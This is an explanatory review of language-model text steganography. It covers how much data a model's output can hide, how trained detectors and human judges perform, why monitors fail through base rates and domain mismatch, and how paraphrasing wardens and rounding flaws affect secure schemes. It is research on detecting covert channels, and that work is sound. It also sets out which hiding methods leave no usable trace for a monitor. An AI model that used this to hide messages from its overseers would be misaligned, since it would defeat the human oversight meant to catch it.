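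In *Semantic Steganography* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), arithmetic coding, Meteor and Discop each hid about 0.18 bits per token in text from the full ChatGLM2 model, or between 2 and 3 bits per sentence. Discop's Huffman-tree version and Meteor differ considerably in efficiency on GPT-2, so the similar results suggest that ChatGLM2's low entropy was the main limit. A compressed version of ChatGLM2, which stores each of its internal numbers in 4 bits and performs worse, left room for almost 50 per cent more hidden data.

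All these models date from 2019 to 2023, so the table doesn't show the capacity of current models. Bai, Yang and colleagues observe that more powerful models seem to have lower entropy, and the range-coding rows fit that pattern.

### Settings and subject matter

Llama 2 7B appears twice in the table, with a payload of 3.57 bits per token in Yan and Murawaki's test and 0.9 in the other. The second test used a slightly higher temperature, which should have increased the entropy. But it also used a cut-off, and its prompt was for a humorous story in the style of a Shakespeare play, while Yan and Murawaki had the model continue ten-word openings from web pages.

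A cut-off can remove a large share of the entropy. Suppose the likely tokens at some position have 95 per cent of the probability and 2 bits of entropy among themselves, and the other 5 per cent is spread evenly over 10,000 rare tokens. The total entropy is 2.85 bits, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes 0.85 bits, or almost a third.

Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy. A hider could hide more data by raising the temperature or removing the cut-off, but the resulting texts would then differ from others in the channel unless those settings were normal there.

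Predictable subject matter has a similar effect. If a model is 99 per cent sure of the next token and has only one alternative, the choice contains 0.08 bits of entropy. A 128-bit message would take about 1,600 such tokens, compared with about 73 choices like the one after "So long and thanks for", which has 1.75 bits. Factual answers contain many highly predictable tokens, such as names and dates, and code contains many more, because variable names must be repeated exactly and brackets must be closed. Bai, Yang and colleagues note that more detailed prompts can reduce the payload further. An imperfect scheme such as Huffman coding also distorts the model's probabilities most at highly predictable tokens, so predictable text can hide less data and makes the scheme easier to detect.

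The entropy of the token sequence is slightly too high a limit on how much can be hidden. Different token sequences can spell the same text, and the receiver sees only the text, so the choice between those sequences can't carry part of the message. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) therefore defines the limit in terms of the model's distribution over visible texts.

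When individual words have too little entropy to hide much, a hider can use the message to choose what the text is about. Bai, Yang and colleagues used the message to select which people, places or things the model had to mention. They hid about 28 bits per sentence, but the sentences were long, so the payload was 0.40 bits per token. The model generated the text normally from its instructions. Any trace would therefore be in the choice of subjects, and to detect it a warden would need to know how often innocent writers in that channel mention them.

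### Pooling many messages

A warden often sees many texts from the same sender and, if the scheme is imperfect, can combine the evidence as if they were one long text. Suppose a sender uses the Huffman scheme to hide 208 bits in each of 100 texts of 10,000 tokens. The best test is right about 54 per cent of the time on a single text, but about 84 per cent of the time on all 100 together, provided that either all of them carry messages or none do. To bring the combined accuracy back to 54 per cent, the sender would have to cut the payload to about 21 bits per text. The total would then be 2,080 bits, the same as for a single text of a million tokens at that accuracy. Barni and colleagues give the same rule for images, with the total payload growing as the square root of the number sent.

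Harmsen and Pearlman note that detectors typically judge each item separately instead of pooling evidence in this way, and treat the whole series as suspicious if any item triggers an alarm. This ignores the weak evidence in the other items and makes a false alarm more likely as the series gets longer. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an innocent sender of 100 texts has a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm.

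Pooling the scores well is difficult because the warden doesn't know how the sender has divided the message among the texts. He may miss one heavily loaded text among 99 innocent ones if he averages the scores, or a few bits hidden in every text if he looks only at the highest score. Ker describes this as a game in which neither side has a single best strategy, and in 2010 he knew of no good general method for the warden.

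Pooling texts doesn't help the warden detect a distribution-preserving scheme that is used correctly, because each text contributes zero divergence. But if rounding or a faulty random number generator introduces even a slight bias, pooling can reveal it. A million tokens generated with adaptive grouping, at 0.00016 bits of divergence each, would contain about 160 bits of evidence, more than enough for the warden to be nearly certain that they carry hidden messages.

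Pooling also magnifies the warden's mistakes about what normal text looks like. In the three-token example, if he gets the temperature wrong by about 0.5%, 10,000 innocent tokens differ from his reference distribution as much as if they carried 208 hidden bits. With a million tokens, an error of 0.05% produces the same total divergence.

Research on radio suggests how much such uncertainty can help a hider. Che and colleagues proved that a sender can hide an amount proportional to n, instead of √n, if the warden knows only a range for the channel's noise level. Sobers and colleagues explain that this advantage disappears if the warden can measure the noise while the sender is silent, but returns if a jammer keeps changing it. By the same reasoning, a warden could learn a model's normal behaviour from earlier innocent texts if the model's settings stayed fixed, but this would be much harder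 if the prompts and settings kept changing in ways he couldn't observe.

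## How well do trained detectors recognise hidden messages in text?

A warden who can't calculate the divergence between innocent texts and stegotexts can train a classifier on examples of both, as image steganalysts do. Published accuracies for such classifiers range from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 99 per cent. Accuracy depends on the hiding method, but at least as much on the quality of the detector and the choice of covertexts.

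### The standard experiment

Researchers collect equal numbers of covertexts and stegotexts, label them and split them into three parts. They train the detector on the largest part, use the second to choose settings (such as when to stop training) and report its accuracy on the third, the test set.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a typical experiment in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*. They trained copies of GPT-2 on film reviews, news and tweets, then generated 10,000 stegotexts for each combination of text type and hiding method. The methods were Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG). For covertexts, they took 10,000 human-written sentences from each collection. They kept a fifth of the texts for testing, or 4,000 per combination. The texts were short, with the human reviews averaging about 26 tokens and the tweets about 11.

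According to the survey by Yan and colleagues, most researchers use human sentences as covertexts and make stegotexts by having a model continue the opening words of those sentences. The survey covers 60 detectors, of which 46 were tested on tweets, 43 on film reviews and 31 on news. These three collections date from 2009 to 2017.

### Networks trained from scratch

The earliest text detectors relied on hand-picked statistics, such as how often a text used each word in a pair of synonyms. They worked much like the chi-square test for images. Neural detectors first turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words with similar uses get similar embeddings.

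FCN, also known as TS-FCN, is a detector from 2019 and one of the simplest. Its single fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, measures how the words in a text are related. A final unit turns these measurements into one score. Like a rich model for images, FCN relies on values that occur together unusually often, but it learns its own weights.

TS-CSW slides filters of several widths along the text. A filter three words wide produces one number for words 1 to 3, another for words 2 to 4, and so on. If training has made a filter sensitive to odd pairings, it will respond to "large sister" wherever the phrase appears. SRNet runs filters over pixels in the same way, but its first layers also remove most of the picture and keep the noise. TS-CSW has no such step, so the subject of a text can interfere with detection.

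TS-RNN uses a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The network runs in both directions, so the summary at each word reflects what comes before and after. The method is based on the observation that hiding a message distorts the probability of each word given the earlier ones, an idea similar to the noise residual in image steganalysis. TS-RNN is given only the text, so it has to learn from examples which words are improbable, whereas a warden with the hider's model could look up the probabilities.

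Many later detectors combine these designs. R-BiLSTM-C, for example, joins a recurrent network to sliding filters.

### Detectors built on language models

BERT is a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. The numbers it uses to represent a word depend on the rest of the sentence, so a detector built on it can use what BERT has already learned about which words belong together. Researchers add a small classifier and train it on covertexts and stegotexts, often adjusting BERT as well. The ALASKA II image detectors also started from networks trained for another task.

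Bai and colleagues went further and fine-tuned Llama, a model with 6.7 billion adjustable numbers. They gave it a text followed by a question about whether the text was steganographic, and trained it to produce the right answer. To save computing time they used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's tables of numbers unchanged and adds a small correction to some of them:

new table = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536. Bai and colleagues trained 4.2 million numbers in total, less than a tenth of a per cent of the model.

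Llama needed the training, because without it Llama was right only 49 to 54 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was right 49 to 70 per cent of the time when the researchers gave it 32 labelled examples in its prompt.

*Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using Llama 2 to detect hidden messages. In generation mode, the prompt describes the task, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, running in full for each token. In classification mode, the prompt omits the description, the model runs only once, and a single extra layer converts the resulting numbers into a probability. The two modes were about equally accurate, but classification mode cut the training time from 29 minutes to 14.

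The size of the LoRA correction made more difference than the choice of model. On a mixed set of stegotexts, increasing the inner dimension of B and A from 8 to 64 raised the accuracy of generation mode from 58 to 67 per cent. With the inner dimension at 64, switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3 added about one percentage point.

Few researchers have taken this approach. The survey by Yan and colleagues lists only five of the 60 detectors as suitable for use with large language models, although most recent hiding methods work with such models.

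### Results up to 2024

Tang and colleagues tested several generations of detector on the same texts, using two hiding systems. VAE-Stega works with small models trained on reviews, tweets and news. LLsM uses a large language model fine-tuned on text from GPT-4. Each range below covers three text collections for VAE-Stega or three settings for LLsM.

| Hiding method | Bits per word | FCN | R-BiLSTM-C | Best BERT-based detector | Llama 2, classification mode |
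|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-Stega, Huffman coding | 5 | 58–74% | 81–94% | 88–98% | 94–99% |
| VAE-Stega, arithmetic coding | 5 | 53–58% | 59–65% | 79–96% | 92–98% |
| LLsM | 1 | 52–55% | 62–65% | 65–71% | 69–75% |
| LLsM | 2 | 51–60% | 61–69% | 66–74% | 73–83% |

Llama 2 detected VAE-Stega's arithmetic coding almost every time in reviews and news, but tests with FCN alone would have made it seem almost undetectable.

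Weaker detectors recognise Huffman-coded text more easily than text produced by arithmetic coding or ADG, probably because Huffman coding makes text too predictable. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, human film reviews had an average perplexity of 254, compared with 262 for arithmetic coding, 256 for ADG and only 119 for Huffman coding. Perplexity alone is therefore a strong clue to Huffman coding, while detecting the other two methods depends on subtler differences.

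Longer texts were also easier to classify, as one would expect if each word adds evidence. The fine-tuned models of Bai and colleagues correctly classified less than 80 per cent of texts under 10 tokens, at least 90 per cent of texts over 20 tokens, and all texts over 70 tokens.

These results are now out of date. Most of the stegotexts came from small models whose writing was often clumsy, and the detectors were trained and tested on the same kinds of text. Detectors usually score higher under those conditions than they would on unfamiliar text.

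### What counts as a covertext

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to detect hidden messages. On film reviews, it was 91 per cent accurate against Huffman coding and 89 per cent accurate against both arithmetic coding and ADG. The similar scores are suspicious, because ADG changes a model's word choices far less than Huffman coding does.

An accuracy of 89 per cent is more than ADG's own distortion can explain. Yan and Murawaki measured a distortion of 0.00016 bits per token on GPT-2. At that level, Pinsker's inequality limits every detector to 52 per cent accuracy on a review of 28 tokens, the average length of the ADG texts, provided that the covertexts come from the same model with the same settings. At Zhang and colleagues' much higher figure of 0.027 bits per word, the limit would still be about 76 per cent.

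However, people wrote the covertexts in this experiment, while GPT-2 wrote all the stegotexts. A detector could therefore score well by recognising GPT-2's writing, without finding any trace of a message.

A test on Discop makes this almost certain. Discop provably leaves the model's distribution unchanged, but a version of the Llama detector trained on a mixture of reviews and tweets still reached 85 per cent accuracy, flagging 76 per cent of the Discop stegotexts and 5 per cent of the human reviews. If the proof applies to the program used in the test, the detector would also flag about 76 per cent of ordinary reviews from the same model. Bai and colleagues could not check this because their datasets contained no such reviews.

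The right covertexts depend on where the warden works. On a forum where people normally write their own posts, machine-written text may itself be a useful clue. A warden who monitors a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote every text, and a detector like this one would raise false alarms there on about three-quarters of the innocent texts.

Bai and colleagues conclude that their detector judges how fluent and sensible a text is. The stegotexts it missed tended to be short and very fluent. If they are right, the detector will become less useful as models write better.

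### Results since 2025

In more recent experiments, the same model often writes both the covertexts and the stegotexts, so a detector has to find an effect of the hiding itself. The table gives the main results.

| Hiding method | Model | Bits per token | Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinStega | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | BERT | 95.5% |
| Anchored sliding window | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | BERT | 74.5% |
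| Arithmetic coding | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | BERT | 56% |
| RTMStega | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 at some tokens, 0 at others | Three networks using BERT | 49–57% |
| SparSamp | GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, Llama 2 7B | 3.4–5.7 | BERT and RoBERTa | 48–52% |
| Range coding | GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, Llama 2 7B | 3.6–5.9 | BERT and RoBERTa | 48–53% |

The first three rows come from *Anchored Sliding Window* (Yan, Meng and Murawaki, 2026). To survive an active warden's edits, WinStega chooses each token using only the last few tokens of text (ten in this test), so a changed word affects the decoding of only a short stretch. But the prompt soon falls outside this window, and the model's token distribution then moves far from normal. The anchored sliding window also keeps the prompt in context, which reduces this shift.

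The researchers made covertexts by having the same model answer the same 500 questions with its full context. Trained on only 600 texts, BERT detected WinStega almost every time. A trained detector can therefore distinguish texts with hidden messages from covertexts by the same model when the hiding method badly distorts the distribution.

Detection accuracy for arithmetic coding with the full context was 56 per cent, which could be luck, because the test set had only 200 texts. But accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent with a smaller version of the model and to 72 per cent with a different set of questions, and luck can't explain 72 per cent. The theory of arithmetic coding can't easily explain it either, because the method's output diverges very little from the model's. A detail of the software or an unintended difference between the two sets of answers is a likelier cause.

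Yan and Murawaki matched their texts more carefully. For range coding and SparSamp, they generated 5,000 pairs of a covertext and a stegotext with each model. The two texts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so a detector could not use length to tell them apart.

The near-chance results fit the proofs for both schemes, but the detectors were trained very little. With batches of 2,048 texts and 20 passes through the data, each detector's weights changed only about 40 to 60 times. Bai and colleagues used batches of four, which gave about 3,000 changes in a single pass. Yan and Murawaki reported no results for a scheme with a known flaw, such as Huffman coding, so it isn't clear that their detectors could have recognised such a scheme.

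### RTMStega

RTMStega, from *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, has no security proof, so the evidence for its security comes mainly from detector tests. For each of three kinds of secret message, the researchers generated 1,000 covertexts and 1,000 stegotexts with Qwen2.5-7B, used a fifth of them for testing and averaged five runs. The detector TS-FCN scored about 49 per cent for every kind of message, LSTMATT 54 to 55 per cent and BiLSTMDENSE 56 to 57 per cent. The paper treats all these results as equivalent to random guessing.

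A fifth of 2,000 texts is 400. The standard error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

A test of this size would often fail to distinguish a detector with a true accuracy of 52 or 53 per cent from one that was guessing. But a guessing detector would score 56 per cent or more in only about one test in a hundred, and BiLSTMDENSE did so, to the nearest point, for all three kinds of message. The three tests may not be fully independent, because they may have shared covertexts, but the results still suggest that the hidden messages left a weak trace in the text.

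The design of RTMStega suggests a much stronger one. At each position the program takes the eight most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and calculates their entropy, E. If E is at least 1.8 bits, the program uses the next three bits of the encrypted message to choose one of the eight. Otherwise it samples normally and hides nothing.

Each of the eight tokens is therefore equally likely wherever RTMStega hides data, whereas ordinary sampling would favour the more probable ones. Among those eight tokens, the KL divergence is

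D = 3 − E

This lies between 0 and 1.2 bits at each position used. If E averages 2.4 bits, twenty such positions in an innocent text would give a warden 12 bits of evidence against a message, or odds of about 4,000 to one. The real evidence is stronger, because ordinary sampling also sometimes picks a token outside the top eight, which RTMStega never does at these positions.

The warden needs the model and the prompt to use this evidence, but the three trained detectors had only the text. They also could not rely on the text's overall predictability, because the researchers had chosen RTMStega's settings to match that of ordinary output. Its stegotexts had a perplexity of 5.5 to 5.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 5.6 for texts without a message. Averaging can hide unusual token choices, because a token that is too improbable at one position can offset one that is too probable at another.

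### Why guessing doesn't prove security

A detector may score 50 per cent because there is nothing to find or because it is a poor detector. Yan and colleagues found in their survey that researchers most often test new hiding methods with five detectors, all from 2019 or 2020: FCN, R-BiLSTM-C, TS-RNN, TS-CSW and a convolutional network. FCN scored between 53 and 58 per cent on the arithmetic-coded texts that Llama 2 classified with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy, so a low score from FCN is weak evidence that a method is secure.

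More test texts would make a small advantage easier to see, but the number needed grows quickly as the advantage shrinks. It takes 10,000 test texts to distinguish 51 per cent accuracy from 50 by two standard errors, and a million to distinguish 50.1 from 50.

Such small advantages matter to a warden who pools many texts from one sender. A detector that is right 52.5 per cent of the time on single texts could be right about 73 per cent of the time when it judges 100 texts together. A test with 400 texts would probably miss the single-text advantage.

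A security theorem holds regardless of the detector's training or the size of the test set, but only if the sender meets its conditions.

Trained detectors are still useful for checking whether a working program meets those conditions. If a detector reliably beats guessing on well-matched texts, either the program or the matching has a fault. If the detector does no better than guessing, there could still be a fault too small for it to find.

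### Human judges

People are good at noticing text that makes no sense. Bai and colleagues give examples of stegotexts that readers found unreadable or irrational but that older detectors confidently classified as innocent. But very short texts give readers almost no clues. One stegotext in that study was "Yep thats a good thing", and one genuine tweet was "No I did not get it".

Yan and Murawaki tested whether people could detect messages hidden with range coding, using 250 texts with hidden messages and 250 without for each language model. Three judges decided whether each text contained a hidden message. They were right 47.8 per cent of the time for GPT-2, 46.6 per cent for OPT-1.3B and 50.6 per cent for Llama 2 7B. With OPT-1.3B, they thought a message was hidden in 41 per cent of the texts that had one and 48 per cent of those that didn't.

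## Do the detection scores hold for unfamiliar text and rare messages?

Researchers usually test a detector on the same kind of text it was trained on, with hidden messages in half of the test texts. In practice, a warden has to judge text from sources the detector wasn't trained on, and almost all of it is probably innocent. Detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar text, and when hidden messages are rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false.

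### Training on one collection, testing on another

A detector trained on tweets may flag ordinary news prose because it differs from tweets, even when it contains no hidden message. This is the text version of cover-source mismatch, and text researchers usually call it domain mismatch. They measure it by training a detector on one of the field's three standard collections (film reviews, tweets and news) and testing it on another, which gives six possible transfers.

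In *Pseudo-label Based Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Text Steganalysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran all six against the Huffman-based method RNN-Stega. At 1 bit per word, their detector, which combines BERT with a recurrent network, was right 84.4 per cent of the time on a collection it had not seen.

The researchers then adapted the detector to the new collection using unlabelled texts. The detector labelled these texts, and the researchers retrained it on its most confident labels, treating them as correct and adding more in each round. This raised the average accuracy to 86.5 per cent. The transfer from film reviews to news gained 5.9 points, and no other transfer gained more than 2.6.

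Accuracy fell as the payload rose, from 86.5 per cent at 1 bit per word to 76.4 per cent at 5 bits. Huffman coding is unusual in this respect because it restricts word choice most at small payloads.

Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *REED*, tested five hiding methods at 2.5 to 5.4 bits per word. BERT averaged 70.7 per cent accuracy when trained on one collection and tested on another, but results varied widely between pairs of collections. For arithmetic coding, its accuracy was 83 per cent when it was trained on film reviews and tested on news, but 50 per cent in the other direction. In the second case, its scores imply that it flagged about 13 per cent of the stegotexts and about the same share of the covertexts.

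Neither set of results includes a test on the training collection, so the loss is hard to measure exactly. For a rough comparison, Tang and colleagues trained and tested BERT-based detectors on the same kind of text, and the detectors scored 79 to 96 per cent on a different system's arithmetic coding.

### Does adaptation help?

Most adaptation methods try to make texts from the two collections look alike to the classifier. SANet, from *Adaptive Domain-Invariant Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Linguistic Steganalysis* (2024), measures the distance between the collections and learns to rely on features that reduce it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Class-Aware Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Linguistic Steganalysis* that this approach can match the covertexts of one collection with the stegotexts of the other. Their method, CADA, tries to match covertexts with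 covertexts and stegotexts with stegotexts.

Lei and colleagues make a simpler correction after training. The detector turns each text into a list of numbers, z, and they subtract the average difference between the two collections:

corrected z = z − (average z in the new collection − average z in the old one)

They also tried two methods for a warden who has no texts from the new collection in advance. One exaggerates each text's position along the line from the average covertext to the average stegotext. The other keeps retraining the detector during the test to make its answers more confident. The table gives averages over the five hiding methods and six transfers.

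| Detector | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANet | Subtract the average difference | 69.3% | 70.9% |
| CADA | Subtract the average difference | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| BERT | Exaggerate the covertext–stegotext difference | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Retrain during the test | 70.7% | 59.4% |

SANet and CADA adapt to the new collection during training, yet neither beat plain BERT, which was trained without any of it. Exaggerating the difference helped with Huffman and arithmetic coding but made BERT less accurate on Meteor and iMEC. It also needs a different strength for each hiding method, and a warden may not know which method was used.

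Subtracting the average has another problem in practice, where messages may be rare. Lei and colleagues followed a benchmark in which half the texts in each collection carry messages, so the two averages are comparable. If nearly all the new texts are innocent, the correction moves the typical innocent text to the midpoint between the old covertexts and stegotexts, close to the detector's decision threshold, and the warden would get many false alarms. He could avoid this by averaging only the old covertexts, but only if he knew that messages were rare.

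### What these transfers leave out

In both studies, people wrote the covertexts and language models wrote the stegotexts, so a detector could again score well by recognising machine writing. BERT scored 77 per cent on Meteor and 67 per cent even on iMEC, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Length may also have helped, since the human tweets averaged 8 words and the machine-written ones 10 to 12. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether a detector of machine writing works on a new subject than about whether a detector of hidden messages does.

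The range of text is also narrow. The "unfamiliar" text always comes from one of the other two standard collections, and the average text is no longer than 23 words. None of it resembles a chatbot's long answers or computer code. Yan and colleagues list unrealistic security tests and the lack of a shared benchmark among the field's open problems.

The hiding method stays the same in every transfer, although a warden may not know the method either. With images, an unfamiliar hiding method hurt detection more than unfamiliar pictures did.

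### Longer answers on new topics

In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) ran a test closer to a chatbot monitor's job. They had Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B answer prompts on ten topics in roughly 64 or 256 tokens. They then made versions of the answers with hidden messages, so the same models wrote the covertexts and the text used to make the stegotexts.

Their rank encoding hides one bit in every token. A key splits the most probable tokens into two groups, and the message bit determines which group the next token comes from. As with fixed bins, this can force an unlikely token even when another is almost certain. Their synonym encoding swaps words in a finished answer. Few words were usable, so each message held only one to four bits, and 52 of the 160 original answers had no usable word. Both methods worked on 104 answers, which became the main test set.

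The detector computes 17 numbers for each answer. Most come from two smaller language models, which measure how probable the tokens are, how much that varies and how many tokens are unusually improbable. Five compare the two models' measurements, and another two concern meaning, including whether the answer addresses the prompt. A logistic regression combines the numbers into a score. Dimgba and Williams trained it on nine topics and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every topic. They set the threshold using only the training topics, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

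| Type of answer | Hidden bits | AUROC | Flagged at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank encoding | One per token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym encoding | 1–4 in total | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| No message | 0 | – | 1 of 104 |

The detector had an AUROC of 0.986 but missed half the rank-encoded messages at the threshold a careful warden would want. It flagged synonym messages no more often than innocent answers. A separate detector trained only on synonym messages reached an AUROC of 0.738, so these messages are probably hard to detect mainly because a few changed words give very little evidence.

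The test used unfamiliar topics but familiar writing models and hiding methods, so a real warden might do worse. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because one false alarm in 104 answers is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02 to 5 per cent.

### When one text in 10,000 carries a message

If a warden uses this detector on a million answers, of which 100 carry a rank-encoded message, it flags 49 of those 100. It also flags 0.96 per cent of the 999,900 answers without a message, or about 9,600, so only about one alarm in 200 is real.

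The general formula, for a share b of texts with messages, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, is

share of alarms that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| Texts that carry a message | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

The top row corresponds to the balanced test sets that most researchers use. Nobody knows which row describes real traffic. Dimgba and Williams cite Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on the same problem in computer security, where attacks are so rare that an intrusion detector's false alarms can far outnumber the real attacks it catches.

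For synonym encoding, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, so the warden would find just as many messages by flagging the same number of answers at random, however common hidden messages are.

If one text in 10,000 carries a hidden message, the rank detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000, with no loss of detection, for half its alarms to be real. To be 95 per cent sure that the rate was that low, the warden would have to run the detector on about 60,000 innocent texts without a single false alarm. The usual test sets contain a few hundred or a few thousand texts.

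### Many texts from one source

A warden who can group texts by sender has a much easier task. A flag on one answer multiplies by 51 the odds that it carries a rank-encoded message, and an unflagged answer has its odds roughly halved. Suppose one sender in 10,000 hides a message in every answer. If the detector flags five of a sender's ten answers, the odds are about 1,200 to one that the sender is hiding messages.

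Even the weak synonym score becomes useful when the warden averages it over many answers. A sender who hides at most four bits per answer needs at least 32 answers to send a 128-bit message. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, averaging them over 32 answers would let the warden catch about 99 per cent of such senders at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With ten answers, he would catch about 64 per cent.

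Assuming that the detector's errors are independent is optimistic. An innocent person who always asks about the same unusual subject, or who writes in a style missing from the detector's training data, may trigger it repeatedly for the same reason, and averaging doesn't remove such errors.

### Knowing the generator and the prompt

Mismatch largely disappears if the warden can run the model that wrote the text with the same prompt and settings, as a company monitoring its own chatbot can. The company can generate as many innocent answers to a prompt as it likes, so it could measure a false-positive rate of one in 20,000 directly instead of extrapolating from a hundred examples. It can also look up exact token probabilities, which the detectors above lacked.

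*STEALTH* (2026) describes two tests of this kind. In one, classifiers using features from the sender's own model detected a comparison scheme labelled ac12 with an AUROC of up to 0.67. The other counts very improbable tokens across a whole collection of texts and compares the total with the number expected from ordinary sampling. With a cut-off probability of 2⁻²⁴ per token (about one in 17 million), the expected count was about 74. Chance would shift that by 8 or 9 either way, so a program that never picked such tokens would be easy to detect across the collection, although no single text would look odd for lacking them.

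Matched covertexts don't help a detector if hiding a message leaves no usable traces in the text. *HiTMS* generated 18,736 innocent answers with the same models and prompts as the stegotexts, and used different questions for training and testing. A detector trained on a mixture of all the configurations still failed. *HiTMS* attributes this to the lack of usable traces, not to a weak detector.

### Rewriting everything

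An active warden can skip detection and reword every text. Dimgba and Williams tested this by having a small model, Gemma-2-2B, paraphrase every answer, then checking whether the receiver could still recover the whole message. They compared this with paraphrasing only the answers that the detector flagged, at the strict threshold and at a more sensitive one.

| What the warden rewrites | Rank messages destroyed | Synonym messages destroyed | Innocent answers rewritten |
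|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Answers flagged at the sensitive threshold | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Answers flagged at the strict threshold | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The same rewriter stopped 103 synonym messages in the top row and one in the bottom row, so a better rewriter would have made no difference in the bottom row. Rewriting everything also avoids the base-rate problem, because it works equally well however rare hidden messages are. The warden doesn't need examples of innocent text either.

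Part of a message can get through even when the receiver can't recover all of it. Here, little or nothing of the rank-encoded messages seems to have survived, since only about half the bits the receiver recovered were correct, as expected from guessing. Other research has found that some hidden communication survives paraphrasing, so the result may not hold for every method.

If one answer in 10,000 carries a message, a warden who rewrites every answer alters 9,999 innocent ones to stop it. If he rewrote only the answers flagged at the sensitive threshold, he would still alter about 3,400 innocent ones. Dimgba and Williams scored 16 innocent answers that the rewriter had changed on how close they stayed to the original meaning, with 1 for an unchanged text. The average was 0.96 and the lowest 0.92. But a high score doesn't guarantee that every name, number or line of code is still correct,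 and the same model did both the rewriting and the scoring. Rewording is probably tolerable in casual conversation but much riskier in a contract, a medical instruction or a program.

Deleting invisible characters destroyed every message that Dimgba and Williams had hidden in them and left the visible words unchanged. They caution that a warden should first check how the deletion affects legitimate formatting and other languages.

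To find out who is sending messages, a warden who rewrites everything would still have to keep the original texts and test those.

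## Where do provably secure schemes leave traces in practice?

A security proof applies to a scheme that calculates exactly and never reuses a random number. In practice, the sender's program rounds its numbers, turns tokens into text and has to stop writing at some point. Each of these steps can leave a trace that the proof rules out in theory. Most are bugs that a careful sender can fix. A more lasting weakness is that the proof compares stegotexts with one particular kind of innocent text, and the warden may expect a different kind.

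### Very unlikely tokens

Arithmetic coding gives each token a stretch of a line proportional to its probability, and a program has to round the length of that stretch. With 32-bit precision, the line has 2³² slots, about 4.3 billion, and each token gets a whole number of them. A token with a probability of one in a trillion gets zero slots, so the program can never write it. Ordinary sampling would almost never write that token either, but a model's vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and most of them have tiny probabilities at any given point. For the model Qwen2.5, *STEALTH* puts the total probability of the tokens that 32-bit arithmetic coding can't write at 1.7 in a million per generated token.

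Cao, Wang and Hu built a test on this gap in *Breaking the "Provable Security"* (2026). According to *STEALTH*, it detects both arithmetic coding and Meteor. This is the test from the previous section that counts very improbable tokens across a collection of texts. Its score is

z = (expected count − actual count) / standard deviation

A large positive z means that unlikely tokens are missing, and a large negative z means there are too many of them. *STEALTH* reruns the test on comments that three models wrote about news articles. The table gives z for three thresholds.

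| How the program chose tokens | Below 1 in 65,536 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, standard software | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary sampling, more exact method | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The coarsest versions of arithmetic coding wrote far too many unlikely tokens, probably because they rounded small probabilities up. With 12 bits there are only 4,096 slots, so if a token with a true probability of one in 4.3 billion gets a single slot, it appears about a million times too often.

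At 32 bits the test found no shortage, as expected from the size of the gap. Even 880,000 tokens, the size of the ordinary samples, would lack only about 1.5 unlikely tokens. On average, about 5 million tokens of innocent text, or 36,000 comments of this length, would contain nine of the unreachable tokens. If a warden found none in that much text, it would be strong evidence of hidden messages, since innocent text would contain none only about one time in 8,000.

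The standard software for ordinary sampling, part of the widely used programming library PyTorch, also failed the test. It adds up probabilities with limited precision, so it picks the least likely tokens too rarely. At the middle threshold, it picked only about 20 such tokens instead of the expected 74 (z = 6.4). A warden who relied on the model's exact probabilities would accuse innocent users. He needs innocent samples generated with the same model and the same software.

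A detector that isn't designed to test for this flaw may barely detect it. When RoBERTa, a language model, was trained to recognise 12-bit arithmetic coding from the words alone, its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59.

A sender can fix the flaw by using more precise numbers, and a proof can account for any remaining rounding error. *STEALTH* calculates that rounding in its own scheme adds less than 0.002 to the warden's advantage, even after he has seen a million messages.

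### Deleted tokens

Different sequences of tokens can spell the same text, so the receiver may split the text differently than the sender did. If the sender's model writes "Hell" and then "o", the receiver's software may read the single token "Hello". In a scheme that recomputes exact probabilities, this one mistake can corrupt the rest of the message.

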